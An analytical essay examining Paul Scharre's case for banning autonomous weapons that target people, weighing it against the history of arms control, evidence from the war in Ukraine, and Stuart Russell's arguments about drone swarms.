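# Paul Scharre's case for a narrow ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons

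## What are autonomous weapons, and why did Scharre expect a full ban to fail?

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon searches for, selects and attacks targets without further human decisions. Militaries have owned a few such weapons for decades, nearly all built to hit missiles, aircraft, ships or radars. Advances in robotics and artificial intelligence have made many more kinds possible, and since 2012 a coalition of non-governmental organisations, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has pressed governments to outlaw them before they spread.

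Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, served as a US Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan. He then worked as a civilian analyst in the Pentagon, where he led the group that drafted the official US policy on autonomy in weapons, which does not ban autonomous weapons. From 2014 he ran a project on the ethics of autonomy at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre judged a ban on all fully autonomous weapons unlikely to succeed and set out three other options for states, including a narrow ban on those that target people. He doubted a full ban would succeed partly because of what "autonomous" means and partly because of how earlier attempts to outlaw weapons turned out.

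### Degrees of autonomy

In chapter 3, Scharre breaks an attack into a loop of tasks: searching for a target, detecting it, deciding to engage it, and engaging it. He sorts weapons by the role people play in that loop.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, automation does some of the work but a person chooses the target. Scharre's example is the American High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM), which uses a sensor to home in on an enemy radar's signal. The pilot already knows of a particular radar and fires at it. HARM flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour over a range of some 90 kilometres, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes and has no time to hunt for another target. In a talk that the Carnegie Council published as *Army of None*, Scharre compared such weapons to a police dog sent after one suspect, rather than a stray that roams the streets and attacks whomever it likes.

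A supervised autonomous weapon runs the whole engagement loop by itself while people watch and can stop it. The Aegis system, which defends US warships against missiles and aircraft, has a mode in which a person approves each engagement. It also has an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself at whatever meets criteria the crew has set. Crews need the automatic mode because a salvo of missiles can arrive faster than people can respond. At least thirty countries had similar defences when Scharre wrote. These systems generally fire at objects rather than people, and their operators sit close enough to disable the hardware if it stops responding to commands.

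With a fully autonomous weapon, no human can intervene in time. The Israeli Harpy attacks radars, as HARM does, but it is a loitering munition, a small expendable aircraft that circles until it finds a target to dive into. It can stay up for two and a half hours and cover up to 500 kilometres. Whoever launches it doesn't need to have a particular radar in mind, only to believe that there may be radars in the area. The Harpy's software chooses which radar to attack without human approval. Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey have bought it.

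Autonomy in this sense has little to do with intelligence. The Harpy is a fairly simple machine with a great deal of freedom in space and time. The US Navy fielded a similar weapon as early as 1982. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile flew a search pattern beyond the horizon to look for Soviet ships, and the Navy retired it in 1994 without ever firing it in combat. Bryan McGrath, a former naval officer who had trained on it, told Scharre that it could not reliably distinguish a warship from a merchant vessel, and that a captain with a few expensive missiles does not want to waste one on empty sea. A drone that can fly home with its weapons unused removes the worry about waste, which is one reason Scharre thought the question would become more pressing.

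### The treaty and its consensus rule

Since 2014, governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 parties and makes every decision by full consensus, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). One government can therefore block a text that all the others want. In 2016, after three years of informal meetings, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts. It had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and its main task was to find a working definition, which Scharre took as a sign of how little states had achieved. The parties did not agree to start drawing up an instrument of any kind until November 2026.

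The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted far more than this. It asked for a comprehensive, pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using all fully autonomous weapons. According to its *Campaigners Kit* (2020), that goal had not changed since Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and five other organisations founded the coalition in October 2012.

### What Scharre took from earlier bans

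In chapter 20 of the book, Scharre lists some forty attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient Indian prohibitions on poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, and gives his own rating of how each one fared. He concludes that success seems to depend on how horrible and how useful a weapon looks, and on how many actors have to cooperate. Nuclear weapons are worse than chemical weapons by any measure of harm, yet the nuclear powers have kept them because they are decisive in war, unlike gas.

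Simple, total bans have lasted better than rules about when and where a weapon may be used. Mines are the clearest example. A 1980 CCW protocol required states to keep mines away from populated areas and to mark their minefields. Compliance would have prevented much of the harm to civilians, but armies did not comply, and the 1997 Ottawa Treaty banned anti-personnel mines altogether. Limits on submarine warfare and incendiary weapons have also worked poorly, while the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers have mostly held.

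The successful bans are "total" in the sense that they state no exceptions to what they prohibit. Several, including the 1925 Geneva Protocol on gas, prohibit only use and let states keep stocks. Scharre observes that the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions declare that a state will never use the weapon, then put the exceptions in the definitions. Australia, for instance, could sign the cluster munitions convention and keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions.

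Legal form matters much less in Scharre's account. States have routinely broken binding treaties, and they have also held back without any treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with neutron bombs. They hold back because they fear the enemy will reply in kind. In the Second World War, Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none, but not against opponents who could retaliate. A treaty mainly provides what the strategist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a line so simple and conspicuous that rivals can settle on it without detailed agreement.

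Some bans have succeeded without inspections, including the 1899 prohibition on expanding bullets and the Geneva Protocol. But states still need some way of knowing whether others are complying. Warships and missile-defence sites are hard to hide, so states can largely monitor them without inspections. Biological weapons are easier to conceal, and the Soviet Union reportedly ran a secret programme that violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which also lacks inspections.

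Scharre's fullest illustration compares gas with the bombing of cities. The European powers had chemical weapons in the Second World War but did not use them on one another, even though they were fighting a total war. Scharre adopts Schelling's explanation that "some gas" raises endless questions about how much, where, against whom and by what means of delivery, whereas "no gas" raises none. Any use of gas would have been an unmistakable decision to escalate.

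The same fear restrained bombing at first. Early in the war, by Scharre's account, Hitler ordered the Luftwaffe to spare cities and keep to military targets because he worried about British reprisals. But both sides were already bombing ships, which led gradually to bombing military targets on land, where civilians inevitably died as well. On 24 August 1940 several German bombers strayed in the dark and hit central London by mistake. The British bombed Berlin in return, Hitler publicly threatened to eradicate British cities, and the Blitz followed. Scharre thinks the limit collapsed because nobody could say exactly where it lay. He does not think that bombing cities was more effective than gas or less hated.

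The comparison between gas and bombers is useful because both sides feared retaliation in both cases, so that fear alone cannot explain the difference. But the cases differ in more than the clarity of the rules. A state could give up gas entirely and lose little, while no air force was going to give up the bomber. Clear rules are easiest to find for weapons that states can do without. Scharre rightly remarks that "no aircraft" would have been a clearer rule than the ones states tried, but it is hard to imagine any major power accepting it by 1939.

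### Three conditions, and how a comprehensive ban meets them

In Chapter 21, Scharre draws from this history three conditions for restraining autonomous weapons. There must be a clear focal point, the weapon's horribleness must outweigh its military utility, and each state must be able to trust that others are not secretly building what it has renounced. He calls the last condition transparency. He thinks a comprehensive ban has trouble meeting each of them.

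The first obstacle to a clear ban is disagreement over what "autonomous" means. Some diplomats use the word for simple robots that hunt over a wide area, others for any missile with a homing device, and others for machines with human-level intelligence. Even if everyone accepted Scharre's categories, HARM and the Harpy would be hard to separate. Both destroy radars with nobody at the controls. They differ in how long and how widely they can search, but there is no natural cutoff between HARM's four and a half minutes and the Harpy's two and a half hours. Aegis and similar systems would be fairly easy to exempt, because they are fixed in place or mounted on vehicles with people inside. To classify some newer missiles, an outsider would have to know the details of their software and how their owners meant to use them.

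Scharre suggests a workable line between robotic vehicles that return and munitions that do not. He considers the vehicles more troubling because a commander can send them on patrol with no sign that an enemy is near. But a ban based on this line would not be comprehensive, because it would leave the Harpy legal, and the Harpy is the standard example of a fully autonomous weapon.

Scharre doubts that a weapon which destroys radars is horrible enough to shock anyone's conscience. The military usefulness of autonomy is clearest in a stealth drone over enemy territory, which the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia, China and Israel were all developing in experimental versions when he wrote. An enemy who cannot see the drone may still be able to jam its radio link, so its owner must decide in advance what it should do if that happens. In his Carnegie Council talk, Scharre said it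 could fly home, take photographs, or strike fixed targets that a person had already approved, much as a cruise missile does. The hard case is a mobile missile launcher that nobody knew about beforehand, which a government at war might badly want the drone to attack.

Scharre's own chapter 19 makes this need look smaller. Jamming is often partial, and a usable picture of a target can be tiny. He reproduces a 12-kilobyte image that is clear enough to tell one vehicle from another and that a link at the speed of a 1990s modem could send in about two seconds. A person could then approve or refuse the strike. Scharre also writes that it is hard to show that fully autonomous weapons are necessary outside immediate self-defence, and that the main reason for building them seems to be the assumption that others might. His evidence therefore suggests that the obstacle to a full ban is less a proven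 need for the weapons than governments' uncertainty about whether their rivals will build them.

That makes transparency the most damaging of the three. Because autonomy lies in software, an armed drone that asks a person for permission and one that does not can be the same aircraft, and turning one into the other may take only "a flip of the switch" or a software patch. Inspectors in peacetime could not rule out that a state had such a patch ready. In wartime, a state whose radar has just been destroyed cannot tell whether a human authorised the strike. Scharre credits most past restraint to the threat of retaliation, but a state cannot retaliate for a breach it cannot detect. He concludes that the CCW was almost certain not to adopt a comprehensive ban, and that if it did, states at war would soon remove the human anyway.

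### Who wanted the ban

Scharre also expected a ban to fail for political reasons. When he wrote, 22 states supported one, among them Pakistan, Cuba, Egypt, Brazil and the Holy See, and he counted no major military power in the group. Great powers had led most earlier efforts to restrict weapons, and democracies concerned about civilians had led those on mines and cluster munitions, but neither group was leading this one. He argued that most of the 22 supported a ban because it would restrict stronger countries without requiring them to give up anything themselves. He also thought they might be misjudging their interests. Protected communications are harder to build than a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself, so full autonomy could in time favour weaker countries.

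States that respect the law had a further reason to refuse. If they signed and a government like Bashar al-Assad's in Syria did not, they would give up weapons that it could still use. Scharre thought the Campaign had no answer to this and had never explained why a leading military power would gain from a ban. The Campaign focused on harm to civilians and said very little about accidental escalation between rivals, a kind of danger that has led great powers to negotiate before.

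The claim about motives is the weakest part of this argument. Scharre infers it from who signed and who did not, and states that support a ban out of self-interest can still be right. His count of supporters is also out of date. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a report from the November 2026 talks by the coalition now called Stop Killer Robots, gives a much larger number, although the two counts measure different things because a binding instrument may regulate weapons as well as ban them. Scharre's claim that no pre-emptive ban has ever succeeded out of concern for civilians is hard to reconcile with his own table, which rates the 1976 convention against using the environment as a weapon a success and lists civilian casualties among its motives. The fear of disarming alone is a more serious obstacle, but it applies to every weapons ban, including those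 that worked. Its importance depends on how much a state would lose by keeping its word, which again depends on the weapon's military utility.

### Goose's replies

Scharre put several of these objections to Steve Goose, who then directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch and had worked on the treaties against land mines, blinding lasers and cluster munitions. Goose accepted that autonomous weapons might be lawful in isolated circumstances, but he had "grave concern" that states would not limit their use to those circumstances once they had them. Scharre thought the precedent of the mines protocol supported Goose's concern, and that campaigners were wise to reject a rule allowing the weapons only in places without civilians. But the two disagreed about whether a total ban could set a limit that would hold.

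Goose told Scharre in October 2016 that settling on a definition was "not a wise campaign strategy at the very beginning." He argued that because a definition determines what a ban covers, it immediately turns the conversation to exceptions. Earlier negotiations supported his view, since governments defined land mines and cluster munitions only at the end. Scharre answered that everyone in those talks already knew roughly what a land mine was.

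Goose's reply answers the complaint that nobody can campaign without a finished definition. The movement also had a rough idea of what it wanted to ban. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva noted that an early Human Rights Watch report, *Losing Humanity*, had already sorted weapons by whether a person must order each attack, can only override the weapon's choices, or has no part in them. And Scharre's own account of the cluster munitions treaty shows that a simple slogan can hold up even when the detailed terms are messy. But delaying the definition only postpones the problem of HARM and the Harpy. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) described the weapons at issue as those that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", a phrase that does not settle the disputed boundary. Goose, in his *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial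 Intelligence* (2015), had called fully autonomous weapons "a new method of war" as well as a new type of armament, and a method is harder to identify than an object such as a mine.

Goose conceded that some states would not join a comprehensive ban at once, but he held that the stigma it created would shame even those outside it: "You have to create this stigma that you don't cross the line." His argument is consistent with Scharre's finding that legal form matters little. Stigma could also change the balance between a weapon's horribleness and its utility, since that balance depends on how people see the weapon. Scharre granted that stigma is powerful but pointed out that it had not stopped Assad from using gas. Goose's answer also does not address how hard it is to shame a government for a violation nobody saw. Gas victims have injuries that show what killed them, whereas a radar that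 a drone destroyed without permission looks the same as one that a pilot chose to destroy.

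## Why might a ban on weapons that target people succeed, and have its premises held?

The second of Scharre's four options for states is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. He gives it a few paragraphs in chapter 21 and hedges throughout. He thinks this ban would draw a clearer line than a comprehensive ban, cover more horrible weapons and require states to give up less military advantage, and that these factors "may make restraint more feasible". He expects that states could still cheat in secret. He made these judgements about the world of 2018, and most of them can now be checked against the war in Ukraine.

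### A line between people and objects

A narrow ban would not have to separate the Harpy from HARM, as a comprehensive ban would, because both attack radars. It would also allow Aegis and similar defences. Scharre adds that nobody was using anti-personnel equivalents of homing missiles or automated defences, so states could avoid negotiating exceptions for weapons they already owned. He borrows the slogan "let machines target machines; let people target people" from John Canning, a US Navy engineer.

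The closest thing to an existing system was a robotic sentry gun that South Korea had placed on its border with North Korea. Scharre treats it as a weapon with a human in the loop, though he admits that other governments have to trust that this is true.

Legal scholarship gives the idea some support. The law professor Rebecca Crootof found that a ban is more likely to work if it is narrow and clearly defines what it permits (summarised in Scharre and Lamberth, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, 2022). She also found that states resist giving up a weapon that has proved useful.

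The line between anti-personnel and anti-matériel weapons is less clear for a drone that can attack both infantry and vehicles. Such drones are now common. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Scharre (2024) noted that Russia and Ukraine both use small drones against personnel as well as vehicles. If such a drone became autonomous, only its software's list of permitted targets would determine which kind of weapon it was.

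States could write a treaty around that list. The Ottawa Treaty similarly excludes anti-vehicle mines from its definition of anti-personnel mines, even those with anti-handling devices that can kill a person. Scharre also observes that successful pre-emptive bans focus on a weapon's purpose. The protocol on blinding lasers prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but doesn't limit their power. States could likewise prohibit autonomous weapons designed or programmed to attack people. But an army can change a drone's target list much faster than it can rebuild a mine or a laser.

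Vehicles with people inside raise a different difficulty. Scharre's distinction depends on what the weapon targets, so an autonomous drone could lawfully destroy a lorry full of soldiers but could not attack the same soldiers once they got out. The rule is usable but odd to defend on humanitarian grounds. It would also not protect civilians in a pickup truck that the software mistook for a military one.

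Soldiers walk beside vehicles and shelter behind them, so a drone that attacks a vehicle will often kill them too. Their commanders could not know whether the drone had aimed at the soldiers or the vehicle. Scharre and Lamberth argue that restraint on submarines and bombers collapsed partly because states found the rules impractical in war. A rule about targets could also fail if each side interpreted a series of attacks differently. The narrow ban draws a better line than the comprehensive one, but a less simple line than "no gas".

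Scharre's treatment of individual targets leaves another gap. He expects militaries to want small, precise weapons for killing particular people, such as terrorist leaders, and he calls these semi-autonomous because a human chooses the target. It isn't obvious whether that label still fits a drone that searches a whole town for one face. A human chose the target, but the drone has much of the Harpy's freedom to roam.

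### Why attacks on people seem worse

Scharre's main argument about horror is that people can't escape an anti-personnel weapon that goes wrong in the way a tank crew can escape a machine that hunts tanks. The crew can climb out and run, but "a person can't stop being human". He also thinks anti-personnel weapons would be easier to turn on civilians deliberately, and that public revulsion at machines that hunt people could be decisive in winning political support for a ban.

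An episode at the start of the book shows how much judgement an attack on a person can require. In 2004 Scharre's sniper team was hiding on a mountain in Afghanistan when a girl of five or six walked a slow loop around them with two goats. The team later realised that she had been reporting their position to the Taliban by radio. Scharre writes that because she was taking part in the fighting, the laws of war would have allowed them to kill her, but nobody on the team suggested it. He argues that a machine programmed to kill lawful combatants would have attacked her.

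In his *Foreign Affairs* article, Scharre added a more practical version of this argument. Many fighters wear no uniform, and software would struggle to tell whether a man with a rifle is a combatant or a farmer protecting his land, or whether a soldier is really surrendering. He refined this point in an interview for the Carnegie Council's *AI & Warfare* (2024). With good data, he said, a machine could probably learn to tell a rifle from a rake better than people can, but whether the person holding it is a valid target depends on what that person has been doing and what is happening nearby.

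This premise has held up best, although the tank example supports it less than it seems to. A crew can escape only if it knows that a weapon is targeting tanks and has time to get out, so it cannot escape a sudden strike. The argument about context is stronger because it applies to every attack on a person.

It is much less certain that horror will be enough to restrain states. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, apparently from late 2025, Scharre said that countries have looked at land mines quite differently since Russia invaded Ukraine. The mine ban is one of the main precedents for stigmatising a weapon, so this is a bad sign for a new ban that relies on stigma.

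### How much would armies give up?

Scharre gives two reasons for removing human control from an attack. Events may move too fast for a person, or the weapon may lose contact with its operator. He repeated both in *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, a Harvard International Review interview from after 2020. In the book he argues that neither reason generally applies to attacks on people. Infantry do not arrive as fast as a missile salvo, and massed assaults have not worked since the invention of the machine gun. Keeping a human in control of a sentry gun delays it by perhaps half a second. He expected the contest over radio communications to matter most early in a war, when militaries would be attacking radars, missile launchers, bases, aircraft and ships.

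Elsewhere in the chapter, he names one exception, which is that a hostage rescue in a place without communications might go better with a fully autonomous weapon, provided it worked properly. This is rare, and states could probably forgo such weapons.

The war in Ukraine is a much larger problem for the argument. Jamming is part of daily fighting along the front, and small drones attack individual soldiers. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the war shows a military case for anti-personnel autonomous weapons, but he still considered them "not as critical" as autonomous weapons for tasks such as destroying air defences.

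Scharre's later work suggests that he may be understating the military case for autonomous weapons that target people. In *Foreign Affairs* he pointed out that electronic warfare units also locate drone operators so that their side can attack them. He told 80,000 Hours that flying some 10,000 remotely piloted drones takes about 10,000 people, whereas one person might launch a swarm of 100 autonomous ones. An army short of trained pilots would therefore have reason to want autonomy even if nobody jammed its signals, for attacks on infantry as much as for attacks on radars.

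### Have autonomous weapons already attacked people?

The best-known claim comes from Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported on fighting in 2020 in which forces allied to the government in Tripoli pursued Khalifa Haftar's troops. The panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating soldiers. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM, which the panel called a lethal autonomous weapon. It said such weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

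That wording describes what the weapon could do. The panel did not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, and its sentence about the pursuit also covered remotely piloted aircraft. STM's chief executive later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The episode therefore shows that a weapon with a reported autonomous mode was present in a battle where soldiers were among the targets, but not that it used that mode against them.

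The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that autonomous weapons were "already being used in some current conflicts". His definition includes weapons that attack objects, so the statement could be true without contradicting Scharre's claim about anti-personnel systems. In 2023 the Ukrainian drone company Saker made a more directly relevant claim, that its Saker Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Scharre described the drone as one that decides whom to kill. He noted that nobody had independently verified the attacks, but he had no doubt that the technology existed.

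Most of the 2026 reporting from Ukraine describes a more limited capability called terminal guidance. A pilot flies the drone to the target, and software then tracks the target and steers the last stretch, where jamming is often worst. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a report for a Norwegian technology magazine, found that pilots still flew the drones manually until this stage, and added that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily.

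Ukrainian outlets also report rapid but incomplete change. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) cited Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment, on drones that can finish a mission after jamming cuts the link to the operator. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported that AI could help drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but could not yet fully replace the operator. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("The development can no longer be stopped", 2026) reported that jamming may be becoming less effective as such drones spread.

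Scharre classes terminal guidance as semi-autonomous if a person has chosen the target, so a narrow ban would permit it even against soldiers. This helps his case, since armies could overcome much of the jamming problem without letting drones choose whom to kill. But the person can end up contributing very little to the choice. Мартищенко's Radio Svoboda report, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Already without an operator"), quotes an enthusiastic description of software that marks a target from a kilometre away, possibly before the pilot has seen it. Once software can find the target and steer the drone into it, the pilot's approval is the only human step left to remove.

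There is therefore much better evidence for drones that finish attacks on targets people have chosen than for drones that choose people to attack. Scharre's claim of low military utility looks weaker than it did in 2018, mainly because he did not foresee how much of the fighting between small drones and infantry would happen under jamming. The claim would be wrong if armies found that terminal guidance was not enough.

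### Secret software and visible factories

Scharre acknowledged that a narrow ban would be hard to verify. Under either ban, nobody could rule out a hidden software patch, and many countries were already fielding armed ground robots that might receive one. Nobody could stop terrorists from building such weapons at home either. But he hoped that large violations would be easier to detect, because producing the swarms of small anti-personnel drones that worry Russell would take large factories, which are hard to hide. If the weapons were of little use, a few small violations might not push other countries to abandon the ban.

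Mass production of drones has since become visible, but observers can learn very little from it about whether a country is complying with a ban. Scharre estimates that tens of thousands of drones, mostly remote-controlled, are operating on the front lines in Ukraine, and he wrote in 2024 that the types in use there could be upgraded to work autonomously. A narrow ban would allow a factory to make these drones, and the same factory could supply the airframes for weapons that violate the ban.

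Scharre and Lamberth addressed this problem in 2022, suggesting that states worried about anti-personnel swarms could prohibit all armed small drones, regardless of their autonomy, because size and weapons are easier to observe than code. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile instead of only the nuclear-armed ones.

This would solve much of the verification problem, but it would remove the narrow ban's appeal, which was that armies would give up little. Remote-controlled small drones are now central to how Russia and Ukraine fight, so it is hard to imagine either country, or anyone who has watched the war, agreeing to give them up. The premise behind Option 2 that has weakened most is that large-scale production would expose cheating.

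### What the ban would leave untouched

Even a successful narrow ban would reduce only the danger to people whom machines select as targets. Scharre says it would not address crisis stability, escalation control or the problem of ending a war. An autonomous ship could still fire on another ship during a standoff, and its government might then have to explain an attack that nobody had ordered.

His third option is a code of conduct for such encounters, which he calls "rules of the road". It would not need to be legally binding, because states that want to avoid an accidental war have their own reasons to follow it. He suggests simple rules, such as "robotic vehicles should not fire unless fired upon", and a requirement that return fire be limited, discriminating and proportionate. In 2024 he gave two examples of such incidents. Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in 2019, and in 2023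 a Russian fighter caused an American Reaper to crash in the Black Sea. People controlled both drones remotely and could decide how to respond. An autonomous drone would do whatever it was programmed to do, including firing back. Scharre's model for an agreement is the 1972 US-Soviet accord on incidents at sea.

Scharre expects these rules to collapse in a full-scale war and says this wouldn't matter, since their purpose is to prevent one. Option 3 therefore has no remedy for the problem of ending wars. He told 80,000 Hours that war has no equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange, although he would like militaries to build limits into autonomous systems so that a person has to act before an operation can continue.

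The fourth option is a general principle about human judgement. Scharre starts from the view that the laws of war bind people, not machines, so a person must decide whether each attack is lawful. That person needs specific information about the target, the weapon, the surroundings and the context. The weapon's freedom must also be limited in time, space, possible targets and means of attack, because a judgement made in the morning may no longer hold in the afternoon.

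Scharre compares such a principle with proportionality, which is open to interpretation but still useful. The principle would not sort weapons into legal and illegal ones, but it could limit some of what the narrow ban misses, such as a drone that roams for hours in search of vehicles. He acknowledged in 2024 that it would also legitimise autonomous weapons that stayed within the rules, perhaps including some that target people. That is a reason to want both the principle and the ban, but in the book he presents them only as separate possibilities.

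### Scharre's position since 2018

For several years Scharre said little about the narrow ban. He did not raise it in the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), a long podcast interview in which he argued that rules based on current technology become outdated. Early bans on poison gas, for example, covered artillery shells, and Germany released gas from canisters instead. He preferred to start by asking which decisions in war people should make even if machines could make them, which is close to Option 4. His objection does not obviously apply to a narrow ban, which defines the weapons it covers by their targets rather than their technology.

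Scharre left the proposal out of his Harvard International Review interview as well. He complained that diplomats were stuck on "to ban or not to ban" and favoured talks about human involvement and rules of the road that the United States, Russia and China might accept. His 2022 report with Lamberth was more favourable to narrow prohibitions in general and discussed anti-personnel swarms as an example, but it closed by recommending dialogue, better tracking of AI progress and careful use of export controls.

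Scharre made the proposal again in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2024, with more conviction than in the book. He wrote that the harm anti-personnel autonomous weapons could do "far exceeds their military value" and that states could ban them before their use became widespread. He criticised a US-led declaration on military AI for placing no meaningful restrictions on these weapons. The ban was now one of five complementary measures, along with a principle of human involvement, shared practices for testing, human control of nuclear weapons, and rules of the road for drones. States could pursue these measures together or separately, so the narrow ban no longer had to be an alternative to Options 3 and 4.

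In the 80,000 Hours interview he again called a full ban "just not realistic" and described an anti-personnel ban as "interesting and worth exploring". He has therefore kept the proposal while conceding part of the argument about military utility that it rested on. He also warned that anyone who wants to deny Ukraine weapons that might help it in the war had "better have a really strong case". He was talking about campaigners for a broader ban, but the warning also applies to his own proposal, because the drones that defend Ukraine attack soldiers as well as vehicles.

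## How far do Scharre and Stuart Russell agree about small anti-personnel drones?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, joined the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013 and became one of the best-known advocates of a ban. He and Scharre both worry about small drones mass-produced to kill people. But Russell expects such drones to become a weapon of mass destruction, which Scharre doubts. Russell also wants a much broader treaty than Scharre thinks the major powers would accept.

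### Russell's argument

Russell starts by pointing out that a weapon without a crew can be far smaller, cheaper and more agile than a tank or an attack helicopter, which has to carry one. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, his 2022 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, he describes a quadcopter (a small aircraft with four rotors) that would be smaller than a tin of shoe polish and could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive.

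He then estimates that an ordinary shipping container could hold a million of them. The arithmetic is plausible, since a 40-foot container has a volume of about 67 cubic metres, or a four-centimetre cube per drone. The whole load would include three tonnes of explosive. But a drone that small was still hypothetical. Russell (2022), in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, acknowledged that a fully autonomous quadcopter still had to be about 50 centimetres across because of its processing and power needs. He expected special-purpose chips to shrink it to a few centimetres.

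A handful of people could launch a million autonomous drones, but a million remotely piloted ones would need a vast number of pilots. Russell told Lucien Crowder (2017) of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that once machines can decide to kill, "you can have as much death as you want". He drew a comparison with Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same task for each of them.

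The weapon would also be selective. Its owner could program a swarm to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic group, and leave the buildings standing. Russell adds that a conflict could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold. Scharre relies on a similar observation to explain how the limits on bombing cities collapsed.

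Russell's concern about drone swarms does not depend on the drones making mistakes. He came to think that campaigners had made a strategic error by focusing on accidental civilian deaths. Scharre's case for a narrow ban relies partly on software being bad at judging whether a person is a lawful target. Better software would therefore weaken Scharre's case, but it would make the swarms more dangerous. Even so, Russell thinks that drones that worked only half the time would be good enough for mass killing.

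Russell also gives the major powers a selfish reason to agree to a ban, something Scharre complained the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had never done. Russell told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that small autonomous weapons could eventually cost as little as a land mine, about £6, and spread as widely as the AK-47. He calls the assumption that only one's own side will have them the "sole ownership fallacy". A group of American biologists and chemists made a similar argument in 1966, when they warned President Johnson that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread once someone perfected them. Richard Nixon later became convinced that biological weapons would make the United States less secure, and he renounced them in 1969.

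### The exchange over *Slaughterbots*

By 2017 Russell had decided that officials and the public did not understand what he was warning about. A senior Pentagon official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films. Russell therefore initiated *Slaughterbots*, a nearly eight-minute film that premiered at the CCW meeting in Geneva that November. In it, a fictional chief executive shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises a face and blasts open a mannequin's skull. Unidentified attackers then use such drones against members of the US Congress and university students. The Russian ambassador objected that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years, but Russell thought a crash programme could produce them in less than two years.

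Scharre replied in December with *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), which called the film effective propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed but objected to four of the film's assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. Scharre thought these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

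Russell answered point by point in an article with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. In a conciliatory response in February 2018, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about how people and institutions would react to it. Thirteen home-made drones had recently attacked a Russian air base in Syria, and Scharre predicted more such attacks, with more drones, greater autonomy and eventually cooperative swarms. He still thought it unlikely that non-state groups could attack on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction".

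### Defences

Scharre's most concrete objection was that chicken wire could stop the drones in the film. He told Breaking Defense, for *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), that jamming, high-powered microwaves, interceptor drones, nets and bullets also work against small drones, and that people would invest more in countermeasures as the threat grew. Russell had told Crowder that he knew of no effective defence. He said that a US Navy laser could shoot down only one fairly large drone at a time, that manufacturers could harden drones against electromagnetic pulses, and that a defensive swarm would have to be in place almost everywhere an attack might come.

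Evidence from the war in Ukraine lends some support to both men. Scientific American's *Drone-on-Drone Combat in Ukraine Marks a New Era of Aerial Warfare* described quadcopters ramming one another and radar-guided interceptors that catch drones in nets. But Schneier's *The Future of Drone Warfare* quoted Pavlo Tsybenko, acting director of a drone academy near Kyiv, as saying that small attack drones were almost impossible to shoot down and that "only a net can help". He expected European cities to need nets too, at least over government buildings.

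So Scharre's suggestion of chicken wire was better than it sounded, at least for protecting a building. It should work even better against a drone with three grams of explosive, which has to get very close, than against Tsybenko's drones, which can carry 2.5 kilograms. But it doesn't protect someone walking down the street, and Russell fears a surprise attack on ordinary people. Jamming is also much less useful against a drone that needs no radio link to its operator.

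### Who would build and use a swarm?

Scharre and Russell disagree less about terrorists than their exchange suggests. Scharre wrote that nothing could keep the technology for crude autonomous weapons out of terrorists' hands. Russell likewise sees no obvious way to stop people from making a few at home. He expects deaths in such attacks to rise from tens to hundreds, and assassinations to become easier, but he doesn't consider this a very different threat from piloted drones. He told Crowder that anyone with only a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots.

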